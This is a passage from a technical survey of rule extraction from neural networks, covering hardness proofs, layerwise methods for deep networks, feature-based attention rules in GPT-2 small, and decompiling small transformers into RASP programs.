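where C(h, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of h. The example reaches this maximum, since 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The formula also separates the effect of more units from the effect of more inputs:

| Inputs | Leaves with 20 hidden units | Leaves with 100 hidden units |
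|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 211 | up to 5,051 |
| 10 | up to 616,666 | up to about 19 trillion |

Adding hidden units enlarges the exact tree only modestly when a network has two inputs, but with ten inputs the tree can become too large to be useful. A network with ten inputs and 20 hidden units has only 241 weights and biases, yet its exact tree could be thousands of times larger. Each test in the tree is also hard to read because it compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. In a deeper network, the sum for a second-layer unit depends on which first-layer units are on, so different branches need different tests.

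Extra layers can multiply the pieces even when there is one input and very few units. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a layer of two units computes

2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

A layer of two hidden units can double an input x and, if the result is above 1, subtract it from 2. As x goes from 0 to 1, the layer's output rises to 1 and falls back to 0. A second layer of the same kind makes the output rise and fall twice, and a third makes it do so four times. Ten layers contain 20 hidden units and produce a graph with 1,024 straight pieces, whereas 20 units in one layer could produce at most 21. If the network outputs "yes" when the final value is above 0.5, an exact list of rules needs 512 separate ranges of x.

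Yet one sentence describes this network: double the number, subtract the result from 2 if it is above 1, and do this ten times. The sentence is short because it describes a procedure, which a list of if-then rules can't do. The choice of language made a similar difference when a single M-of-N rule replaced thousands of conjunctive ones, and when a two-rule grammar replaced an endless series of automata for balanced brackets.

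These counts are all maximums, and the folding network was deliberately constructed. A trained network may have far fewer pieces, or many pieces that barely differ from their neighbours.

### Hard to find, even when short

Counting leaves shows that an exact description may be too long to write down, and complexity theory shows that even a short one may be very hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of well-known problems that have no known fast algorithm. ("Fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.) Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, credits the main result to a 1996 paper by Mostefa Golea, one of Tickle's colleagues. In Zhou's summary, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from the data, which means that skipping the network doesn't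 avoid the difficulty.

A network that Wurm constructs helps to explain why. It encodes a puzzle called 3SAT, which consists of a list of clauses such as "a or b or c" and "not a, or not b, or c". To solve the puzzle, one must make every variable true or false so that each clause contains at least one true statement. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and works in three steps:

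- For each variable x, it computes 2x − 1, which stands for "x is true", and 1 − 2x, which stands for "x is false". It raises negative results to 0, so at most one of the two is positive.
- For each clause, it adds up the three values that the clause mentions and caps the sum at 1.
- It adds up the values of all q clauses and subtracts q − 1. If the result is negative, it outputs 0.

When a = 1 and b = c = 0, both example clauses equal 1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If a puzzle has no solution, every input leaves at least one clause at 0, so the output is always 0.

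With this network's inputs restricted to 0 and 1, a single rule, "always no", describes it exactly if the puzzle has no solution. If the puzzle has a solution, an exact description must include some way to get a "yes". An algorithm that could quickly extract exact conjunctive rules whenever a short set of them existed could therefore be used to test for a solution. One would run it for as long as it might need to produce "always no", and if it hadn't done so by then, the puzzle would have a solution. This would solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, which few computer scientists think possible.

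Extraction is harder still for pedagogical methods, which can only query the network. With thirty yes/no inputs, the network might output "yes" for just one combination out of about a billion. In the worst case, a pedagogical method would have to try every combination to rule this out, however it chose its queries.

Wurm studies how to check rules that another program has already extracted. For the network above, the rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Checking such rules is therefore co-NP-complete. Every false rule has a short proof that it is false, which states which units are on and which of the rule's conditions hold, leaving only linear inequalities to solve. Nobody knows a fast way to confirm every true rule. The result covers M-of-N rules, rules about weighted sums, and statements such as "raising this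 input never lowers the output". For the last kind, Wurm runs two copies of the network side by side and compares their outputs. He writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, but Thrun's interval analysis did this for single rules in 1995.

### One decision at a time

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) shows that explaining a single decision can also be NP-hard. Suppose a network outputs "yes" for an input, and a user wants the smallest explanation, found by switching off as many of the "on" features as possible without changing the output. The proof starts from a Boolean formula with n − 1 variables and adds one spare variable. The classifier outputs "yes" if the original variables satisfy the formula, or if all n variables are on. When the input has every variable on, none can be switched off if the formula has no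 solution, but at least the spare variable can be if it has one. Finding the smallest explanation therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution.

Allowing some exceptions makes the explanation shorter but not easier to find. In Craven's five-input unit, the answer is certainly "yes" when x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. If a user accepts 75 per cent certainty with the other inputs set at random, it is enough that x1 and x2 are true, because only one of the four combinations of x3 and x5 gives a "no". *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest such set of inputs for a neural network is NP^PP-hard. NP^PP is thought to be harder than NP, because even checking one candidate set means counting how many combinations of the remaining inputs give each answer.

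### Recurrent networks and strings of any length

Recurrent networks add another difficulty, because their inputs have no maximum length. With unlimited precision, a recurrent network could simulate any computer program as it read a string. For example, it could run a program while reading a string of 1s and accept the string if the program had halted by the end. This network would reject every string if and only if the program never halts, so deciding whether it agrees with an automaton that rejects every string would also decide whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can decide for every such network and automaton whether they agree.

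The comparison is possible in principle because computers store numbers with limited precision. But 100 hidden units with 32 bits each have 2^3200 possible hidden states, which is too many to check in practice.

### What the proofs leave open

These results concern the hardest possible networks. A network built to encode a logical puzzle may have little in common with one trained to recognise promoters, and an algorithm that is impractically slow on the first might finish quickly on the second. Practical experience with verifiers is somewhat encouraging, since the winning program in Ladner and colleagues' competition finished most of its tasks, at least on classifiers trained to be easier to check.

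Some network structures also make extraction easier. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, put the possible inputs in a partial order and use it to reduce the search. In Craven's unit, for example, x3 has a positive weight, so if the unit outputs "yes" for some input, it will still output "yes" when x3 is switched on, and the second case need not be tested. For networks they call regular, the algorithm is sound and complete: every rule is true, and the rules leave nothing out. It divides other networks into regular parts, extracts rules from each and combines them. The combined rules are still true, but they may not cover everything.

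The proofs also assume that the user wants an exact answer. Testing a description on a sample of inputs takes much less computation, but it may miss rare behaviour.

But an easier search wouldn't guarantee a readable result. The shortest list of rules for the folding network has 512 ranges, however much computing power we use to find it.

### From one hidden layer to several

Researchers designed most published methods for small networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 distinct methods in the 89 papers they reviewed and, citing an earlier review, say that most were designed for networks with no more than three hidden layers. Of the 81 methods, 78 are meant to describe the whole network, and only three explain single decisions.

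DeepRED is one of the few extraction methods designed for deep networks. It extends an earlier method, CRED, which learns decision trees that predict the activations of hidden and output units. DeepRED does this layer by layer, so the rules for each layer refer to the layer below. It then merges the rules until they refer only to the network's inputs. It also prunes inputs that seem unimportant.

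Merging is the dangerous step. Suppose one rule for "yes" has three conditions, each about a unit in the third hidden layer. Suppose also that every condition, at every layer, can be met in two ways, and that each way is a rule with three conditions of its own. Substituting one layer at a time gives:

| Conditions now refer to | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| third hidden layer | 1 | 3 |
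| second hidden layer | 8 | 9 |
| first hidden layer | 4,096 | 27 |
| inputs | about 550 billion | 81 |

Many of these rules would contradict themselves or repeat others, so the final list could be much shorter. But a program that removes such rules only at the end must first generate them all. A later method, REM-D, merges each set of rules as soon as it generates them, and replaces the tree learner C4.5 with its successor, C5. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, the running time of DeepRED and REM-D can still grow exponentially with the network's depth.

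They credit another method, ECLAIRE, with overcoming this exponential growth. One way to avoid it is to learn rules that predict each hidden condition directly from the network's inputs. A rule then needs only one round of substitution, however many layers lie below it. In the example, the rule about the third hidden layer would become eight rules about the inputs. However, such rules no longer describe how each layer uses the one before it, and they come close to a pedagogical description of a hidden unit.

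Another approach is to train a network that will be easier to describe. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe tree regularization, which adds a term to the training objective so that the network's boundaries resemble those of a decision tree. Trees extracted from these networks gave better results than trees from networks trained with standard penalties. This may suit somebody who is free to choose the network, but Craven's objection to special training also applies.

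El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that pedagogical methods suit deep networks best because they need only inputs and outputs. They advise against methods that treat extraction as an optimisation problem by searching for the inputs that make a given class most likely, because every extra layer complicates the formula to be maximised. They also share Thrun's doubts about interpreting single units, and suggest that the intermediate terms in the rules should perhaps refer to patterns across groups of units.

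Their recommendation makes sense for running time. Querying a larger network takes longer, but the tree learner works the same way however many layers produced the answer. The difficulty reappears as a larger tree or lower fidelity, as it did for TREPAN on promoters, even though those networks had only one hidden layer.

Some methods instead explain one decision at a time. LORE, one of the three local methods in the review, generates inputs similar to the one the user asks about, labels them with the network, and fits a small decision tree to the labels. The tree provides a rule for the decision, along with changes to the input that would have reversed it. It only has to match the network near that input, so it can stay small even if the network is enormous. But the rule is unreliable for inputs elsewhere, and a set of such rules doesn't describe the network as a whole.

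### When a faithful description stops being readable

Wurm proves that no finite set of simple rules can completely determine the function of a ReLU network that outputs a number, unless that output never changes. For example, suppose a network's output equals its input x whenever x is between 0 and 1. A thousand rules could divide this range into narrow bands, such as "IF x is between 0.400 and 0.401 THEN the output is between 0.400 and 0.401". Another network's output could rise and fall slightly within each band and still obey every rule.

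This limit doesn't apply to the seven-leaf tree because its leaves contain formulas instead of fixed ranges. It also doesn't apply to the ten-leaf version, which outputs only "yes" or "no" and is always right. But that tree has to test weighted sums such as 2x + y. A finite tree that tested one input at a time could not follow a sloping boundary exactly, just as Thrun's boxes could not fill the space beside a curved one.

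Even when a faithful description of a network exists, someone has to decide how long it can be. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) makes this choice explicit. It extracts M-of-N rules and scores each one by its error and its complexity, with a parameter β that sets how much complexity counts. If β is zero, the method selects the most accurate rule, regardless of complexity. If β is large enough, it selects a rule that has a single condition or always gives the same answer. The choice of β depends on how much error the user will accept in return for a simpler rule.

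The result also depends on how one measures complexity. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction* counts the conditions that an M-of-N rule would contain if it were written out as conjunctive rules:

M × C(N, M)

By this measure, before scaling to a common range, "at least 2 of 3" has a complexity of 6. Craven counted only the listed conditions, which gives 3. The two measures differ far more for larger rules. The second question in Craven's tree for protein-coding DNA asks whether at least 14 of 28 conditions hold. Its complexity is 28 on his measure and about 562 million on the other.

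The smaller figure reflects how much work it takes to apply the question, while the larger one reflects how many different combinations satisfy it. The number of combinations may be why the question's meaning is so hard to state. We can't tell from either formula where a particular reader will get confused.

How much fidelity to give up for a shorter description depends on its purpose. Zhou distinguishes rule extraction *using* neural networks, which aims for accurate and readable rules, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to explain how a network works. His algorithm could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings, and he asks which a user should prefer. He would ignore fidelity for the first purpose, so a user can cut a long list of rules freely as long as the shorter list still gives the right answers. For the second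 purpose he would ignore accuracy, and he regards rules that outperform their network as undesirable because they can't show how it works. A researcher who wants to understand a large network therefore can't shorten its description just by keeping the rules that perform best.

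## What rules have been extracted from transformers by reading their internals?

Decompositional methods need parts of the network that a person can name. MofN worked on networks whose units KBANN had named in advance, but the units of an ordinary transformer have no names, and few have a clear meaning. Some researchers therefore search a transformer's activations for meaningful features first, then look for rules that connect them. Others multiply out the weights until only tokens and positions remain, and write the result as a program.

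### How a transformer passes information along

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector and adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, a running total kept at every position. Each part of the network reads this total, computes something from it and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the network turns the total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

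Every layer contains attention heads and a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP. The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. A head multiplies the query at the current position by the key at every position so far, which gives each position a score. If position i has the score sᵢ, its weight is

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₜ))

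and the head's output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights always add up to 1, so one position can gain attention only if others lose it.

### Features instead of units

Thrun's objection to reading single units applies with extra force here, because a network can represent more features than it has units. It does this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A made-up layer with two units has room for three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

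| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.87 |

Neither unit stands for a single feature. But a measurement along A's direction gives 1 when A alone is active and −0.5 when B or C alone is, so a threshold at zero picks out A. This works only if few features are active together. When A and B are both active, each measures 0.5, and when all three are active, the vectors cancel out. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) names such overlapping directions as a serious obstacle to recovering symbolic expressions from transformers.

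A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for these directions. It writes an activation vector x as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + error

where each d is the direction of a feature and each f, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises active features, so most of the strengths are zero for any one token. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream has 768 numbers at each position. One public autoencoder for it has 24,576 features.

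Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by asking a language model to summarise them. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, consider this subjective and often misleading. They look for rules instead, and cite the surveys by Andrews, Jacobsson and El Mekkaoui for the tradition they continue.

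### Rules between pairs of features

Their method explains one attention head at a time. They trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, with 2,048 features per head, and asked what makes a given output feature active. If u is the direction that detects this feature, and Q, K and V are the head's weight matrices for queries, keys and values, replacing x by its sum of features breaks the head's computation into two kinds of score:

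value score(k) = u · V d(k)

attention score(q, k) = Q d(q) · K d(k)

The value score measures how much feature k raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly feature q at the current position makes the head attend to feature k at an earlier position. Both depend only on the weights and the feature directions, so computing them doesn't require running the network on any text.

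When both scores are positive, they give a skip-gram rule: IF k was active earlier AND q is active now THEN the output feature is active. Any number of tokens can separate k and q. Describing an output feature usually takes several such rules, joined by OR, so the description has the same form as SUBSET's lists of conjunctive rules.

One output feature in the first layer is most active on texts such as "If that's his attitude, then" and "If you want to take the risk, then". Its highest-scoring pairs include these, with the product of the two scores added:

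| Earlier token | Value score | Current token | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.0082 |

The top pair gives the rule "IF 'If' came earlier AND the current token is 'then' THEN the feature is active", which explains most of the feature's observed behaviour. The features in this table have simple names because they come from the first layer, where each input vector belongs to one token.

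With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 features with the highest value scores and find the 100 features that attend most strongly to each, which gives 10,000 pairs. They rank these pairs either by the product of the scores or by how much the output feature changes, on some training text, when a pair's attention score changes. The second ranking catches more of the output feature's activity with fewer rules, but it also produces more false alarms.

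### What is absent, and how often

A second kind of rule describes something that switches a feature off. One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, on a "com" that follows "://". The pair has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. The token "twitter" has a value score of −0.007, so it barely lowers the feature directly, but its attention score is higher, at 0.097. If "twitter" takes half of the attention that "://" would otherwise receive, and both are equally active, the contribution falls from 0.119 to

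(0.119 − 0.007) / 2 = 0.056

Nearly all of this fall comes from the lost attention. Someone reading the texts that most activate the feature would see web addresses and have no reason to suspect an exception for one website. Friedman and colleagues call these absence rules and call the interfering features distractors.

They also tested the effect directly in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the front of texts that activated a feature. On average, the activation fell further with each copy. This is better evidence than a correlation in ordinary text, since only the added words changed.

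It is less clear how common absence rules are. The paper's abstract reports them in over a fourth of features as early as the first layer, its introduction gives over a third, and its results section reports that a majority of skip-gram features have a distractor. An appendix shows the share rising in higher layers, so the majority may refer to the whole network and the lower figures to the first layer. All these counts cover only each feature's best pair. A distractor in the weights may also rarely matter in practice, since only 5 to 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor.

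Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Attention computes an average, which makes this less obvious than it sounds. Suppose a head attends equally to every "games" in a text and to the marker at the start, and to nothing else. If "games" occurs n times, it receives

n / (n + 1)

of the attention, which is 1/2 for one occurrence, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. A threshold of 0.6 then gives the rule "at least two". This is an M-of-N rule whose conditions are positions in the text. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, though they isolated only a few examples of such rules.

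### How well the rules fit GPT-2

Skip-gram rules were tested on 100 randomly chosen features from each head. The rules had to predict whether a feature was active, and were scored on precision (the share of predicted activations that occurred) and recall (the share of actual activations that the rules predicted). Around 100 rules described a majority of features well. Features in later layers generally needed more rules and were described less well.

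This may be partly because the autoencoder's features are poorer units there. The rules also get longer, because a feature in a later layer may depend on an earlier rule, which gives patterns such as "a, later b, later c". The method has no rules for the MLPs between attention layers, so substituting one layer's rules into the next leaves the MLPs out.

The test was also easy. For each feature, the active examples were the ones with the strongest activation, and the inactive examples were random texts with zero activation. (The main text gives 100 of each and the appendix 150.) A faulty rule for the "If … then" feature that ignored "If" and predicted activity on every "then" would score nearly as well as the correct rule. It would catch almost all the active examples, and few of the random inactive ones would contain "then". Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore favours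 recall over precision. It also leaves out weak activations.

Even if the rules fit perfectly, a full description would need about 29 million of them, at a hundred rules for each of 2,048 features in each of 144 heads, excluding the MLPs. The rules are useful for studying a particular feature, but describing GPT-2 as a whole would need a different approach.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

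RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in 2021, after their work on extracting automata. Tracr, a later compiler, turned RASP programs into transformer weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovering programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way.

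Their dialect, D-RASP, begins with two variables, "token" and "pos", which record the token at each position and the position itself. It has four main operations:

- *select* gives a score to each pair of positions, as queries and keys do.
- *aggregate* turns the scores into attention weights and takes the average.
- *element-wise operation* applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
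- *project* turns a variable into logits.

The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. An attention score is the product of two such sums, so it expands into a sum of products, as (a + b)(c + d) does. In the first layer, each sum has a token part and a position part, which gives four *select* lines: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A one-layer, one-head transformer becomes a 13-line program.

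Each *select* line contains a matrix. In the token-with-token line, the rows and columns are tokens, and the entry for "cat" and "dog" is the query that "cat" produces multiplied by the key that "dog" produces. The hidden units don't appear in the resulting matrix, so rules can be extracted without interpreting them. Superposition is therefore not a problem for this part of the network, and Thrun's objection no longer applies. The MLPs are harder because their functions can't be multiplied out in the same way.

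Layer normalisation is another obstacle. It rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each attention layer or MLP processes it. The scale depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of its parts can't be separated. Huang and colleagues replace the changing scale with a constant. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer. In practice they train the constants and accept a close match.

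### From sixteen million lines to three

The exact program is unreadable for any transformer with more than a layer or two. With four heads per layer, and with each MLP split so that it handles every variable separately, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The number of *select* lines grows with the square of that:

| Layer | Variables it reads | *Select* lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
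| 2 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 |

Including the other operations, the program for a one-layer model with four heads is 56 lines long, and the program for a four-layer model is 16,201,616 lines long.

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the long program by pruning the model in three stages. They first remove connections between whole components, each of which corresponds to many lines, then the paths through what is left, and finally individual query–key products. Each connection has a gate that training can open or close. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, or with zero in the final stage. The training objective penalises open gates and any difference between the pruned model's output probabilities and the original's.

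They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with standard ones from a library, such as "attend to the previous position" or "attend to the same token". A replacement stays only if the program still matches the model well enough.

For one task, they trained transformers to read a string of letters and name the most frequent. Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line program shrank to three lines:

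1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)

In line 1 the list of selectors is empty, so every position gets equal attention and a1 holds the frequency of each token. As Bakalova (2026), a co-author, explains in a post that shares the paper's title, the token with the highest value in a1 is then the answer. Line 2 passes each letter's frequency on as that letter's logit, multiplied by 10,000, and a further setting makes it ignore the markers at either end of the string. Line 3 turns the logits into probabilities. For the string "babc" and its two markers, the steps are:

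| After | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| line 1 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| line 2 | 1,667 | 3,333 | 1,667 |
| line 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same three lines work for longer strings. In a string of 150 letters, a one-letter lead still separates the logits by 66, which is more than enough to decide the answer. The final program agreed with the one-layer model on 99 per cent of inputs and with the four-layer model on 100 per cent, after rounding.

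### What the other programs do

The program for copying a list in which no number repeats uses attention twice. The first operation records the previous number beside each number. The second uses these records to find the next number to copy. If the list is "14 23 6 9" and the program has just written 23, it looks for the number with 23 recorded beside it, which is 6, and copies it. Other researchers have found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in language models. Huang and colleagues therefore think that language models may contain readable programs for particular tasks, although they doubt that a short program could express a whole model.

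Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Like the letter program, it averages over all positions, so it computes frequencies rather than counts. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so the program can compare other frequencies with the marker's. An opening bracket is allowed when the frequency of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the frequency of the marker. The string may end only when the two kinds of bracket are equally frequent. Changing the maximum depth would change only one number in this program, whereas an automaton for the same language would need a separate state for every depth.

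A program can be more complex than its number of lines suggests. The sorting program has five lines, but the first contains a matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or more than 22,000 entries. A picture of the matrix makes the pattern easy to see, with each number attending most to slightly larger ones. Across the published programs, the library replaced only 34 per cent of *select* operations, 30 per cent of projections and 19 per cent of element-wise operations. Readers have to interpret the remaining operations from diagrams.

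### Which models could be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a model as generalising in length if it was right on at least 90 per cent of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They counted decompilation as successful if the pruned program matched the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs of all lengths. This standard is demanding for tasks with long answers, because a single different token counts as a mismatch.

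| Tasks | Generalised in length | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition. For each task, the table counts the model that generalised best among many with different sizes and settings.

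Some of the programs counted as successes matched their models less well after the last round of simplification, which replaced learned operations with standard ones. Agreement fell from 92 to 80 per cent for a model that solved three interleaved majority problems, and from 94 to 86 per cent for a model that counted from one number to another. These were exceptions, since the average over all decompiled models stayed at 95 per cent, but in both cases the human-readable version fell below the 90 per cent standard.

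Decompilation is also less closely linked to length generalisation than the table suggests. Bakalova's team trained ten models per algorithmic task from different random starting weights. Two of the ten interleaved-majority models were decompiled although none had generalised, an exception to Bakalova's statement that "models that do not length-generalize cannot be decompiled". For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten models generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

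### A fact about the models, or a limit of the method?

Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a scientific finding. Earlier theory had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. They argue that a model that doesn't generalise probably relies on a collection of shortcuts, so there is no short program to extract.

Some of their results support this. When they pruned the failed models again with the original layer normalisation in place, most still needed a large share of their connections, so the constant scale was not the only obstacle. They also tried to decompile six models that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs, requiring the programs to match the models only up to 50 tokens. Three could then be decompiled, but the other three could not, even though they gave the right answers at those lengths.

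But this doesn't easily explain the five formal languages whose decompilations failed, because all five models were right on every test string. One of the languages consists of brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and the model for depth two was the same size as the one for depth three, so depth three is unlikely to be the only one without a simple solution. In all five cases, the part that failed was the fixed scale for layer normalisation. The models may have used the changing scale as part of a simple algorithm that D-RASP can't express. One of the five languages is a partial exception, since theory predicts that a closely related dialect can't represent it.

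Similar caution applies to a model that learned to copy lists without repeats. After 1,400 training steps it was right on 99.2 per cent of inputs of 51 to 100 tokens, which were longer than any it had trained on, but the method could not decompile it until the end of training. The model may have changed its algorithm in the last few steps, or it may equally have had nearly the same algorithm at step 1,400 but relied a little more on layer normalisation.

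The paper acknowledges that decompilation may fail for a model with a short program, and calls this uncommon. The search could also miss a program that D-RASP can express, just as Stanton and colleagues' students missed their teachers' weights. A successful decompilation is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it produces a program that anyone can run and compare with the model. A failure could mean that the model is complicated, the language is too narrow or the search went wrong.

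### Different programs with the same answers

A program can match a transformer on every test and still describe the wrong mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count duplicates. They turned each algorithm into 100 different transformers. All 600 were right at least 96 per cent of the time, so their answers alone would hardly show which algorithm each transformer used. Comparing their internal representations was more informative. The average similarity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between the sorting and the counting ones.

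*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two RASP programs that detect, without errors, an "a" directly followed by a "b". One tests for the pair as a unit, while the other combines two separate tests, "the previous letter is a" and "the current letter is b". When compiled into transformers, the programs give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters.

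D-RASP programs are partly protected from this problem because Huang and colleagues obtain them by removing parts of the model, and each attention line names the layer and head it came from. The results were also fairly stable. For 17 of 21 models, every successful pruning run kept a set of connections that contained the published set or lay inside it. Ten models trained to find the most frequent letter, starting from different random weights, all gave the same program. On the copying task without repeated pairs, however, models of the same size gave two different programs. One combines three neighbouring symbols in an MLP, and the other uses only attention.

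### Compared with MofN

Both new methods have counterparts for most of MofN's steps:

| Step | MofN | Attention rules | D-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to read | units named by KBANN | features from an autoencoder | tokens and positions |
| Limit the search | group links of similar weight | shortlist 10,000 feature pairs | prune connections before single lines |
| Remove what seems unneeded | drop groups that never change the unit's state | keep the top-ranked pairs | close gates that barely affect the output |
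| Repair the damage | retrain the biases | no repair | train replacement constants |
| Simplify | replace weights with a count | ignore the size of positive scores | replace matrices with standard operations |
| Check | accuracy and fidelity of the whole rule set | precision and recall for one feature | share of inputs with the same complete answer |

The letter program uses MofN's main idea, which is to replace equal weights with a count. MofN first made the weights in each group equal. Line 2 of the program gives every letter the same weight, so only the frequencies matter.

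The attention rules are more exposed than D-RASP to MofN's main weakness, which is that many weak links can add up. An attention score is a sum over all the active feature pairs at two positions, but each rule covers only one pair. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, the pair "If … then" has a positive score, but a negative score for distance might outweigh it when the two words are far apart. The rule would still predict that the feature is active. D-RASP's gates account for such sums because training compares the outputs of the whole pruned model with those of the original.

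The repair step also differs. MofN retrained its biases on the correct answers, even where the network had been wrong, while Huang and colleagues train their constants to reproduce the model's own output probabilities, right or wrong. But for the matrices that no standard operation could replace, they simplify the entries while training on the original task's loss, which favours the correct answer over the model's answer. They stop if agreement with the model drops too far.

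Match accuracy would hardly reveal the effect, because the decompiled models made so few mistakes. The one-layer model for the most frequent letter was right on 98.4 per cent of the longest inputs. A program that was always right would match it on 98.4 per cent of them, well above the standard for success, without reproducing any of the model's errors.

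## What can be extracted from a transformer by querying it?

Querying a transformer doesn't require its weights, so it also works on commercial language models that outsiders can reach only by sending them text. The number of layers doesn't matter either, which is why El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommended pedagogical methods for deep networks. But TREPAN and L* relied on conditions that language models don't meet.

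### What the older methods relied on

TREPAN built its inputs from a short list of features, at most 64 in the 1995 experiments. A language model takes text as input, and if its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, almost all gibberish. The model would respond to gibberish, but its responses would reveal as little about its ordinary behaviour as a network's answers to TREPAN's impossible telephone records revealed about that network's.

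L* generates the strings it queries, but the number of membership queries grows with the size of the alphabet. The ten-state example that needed at most 7,600 queries with three symbols could need up to 95 million with 50,000 symbols.

The older networks also had only a few possible outputs. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so researchers must choose a cut-off to decide which tokens it allows. If the replies are paragraphs, researchers must sort them into classes before extracting rules.

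Weiss and colleagues' search for counterexamples used a hidden state that the network updates after each symbol. A transformer can access any earlier token, so it doesn't need to summarize the text in one vector. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that transformers therefore have no built-in incentive to compress the past into a compact state.

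### Automata by way of a recurrent network

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, supplied the missing state with a recurrent network. They used encoder-only transformers such as BERT, which read a whole string at once and classify it from a single vector. They trained the recurrent network to give the same yes-or-no answers as the transformer and to finish each string with a hidden state close to that vector. Then they ran L* on the recurrent network, using Weiss and colleagues' method of finding counterexamples.

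They tested this on 16 regular languages: Tomita's seven; binary numbers divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5; and five others. Each dataset had roughly a thousand random strings, about half of them in the language. For eight languages, the transformer made no mistakes and the automaton matched it on every string. The table gives the results for the other eight, in per cent.

| Language | Transformer is right | Recurrent network agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
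|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets up to two deep | 98.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Brackets up to four deep | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 76.0 |
| Divisible by 3 | 47.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Divisible by 5 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Parity (odd or even number of 1s) | 50.1 | 49.9 | 99.6 |

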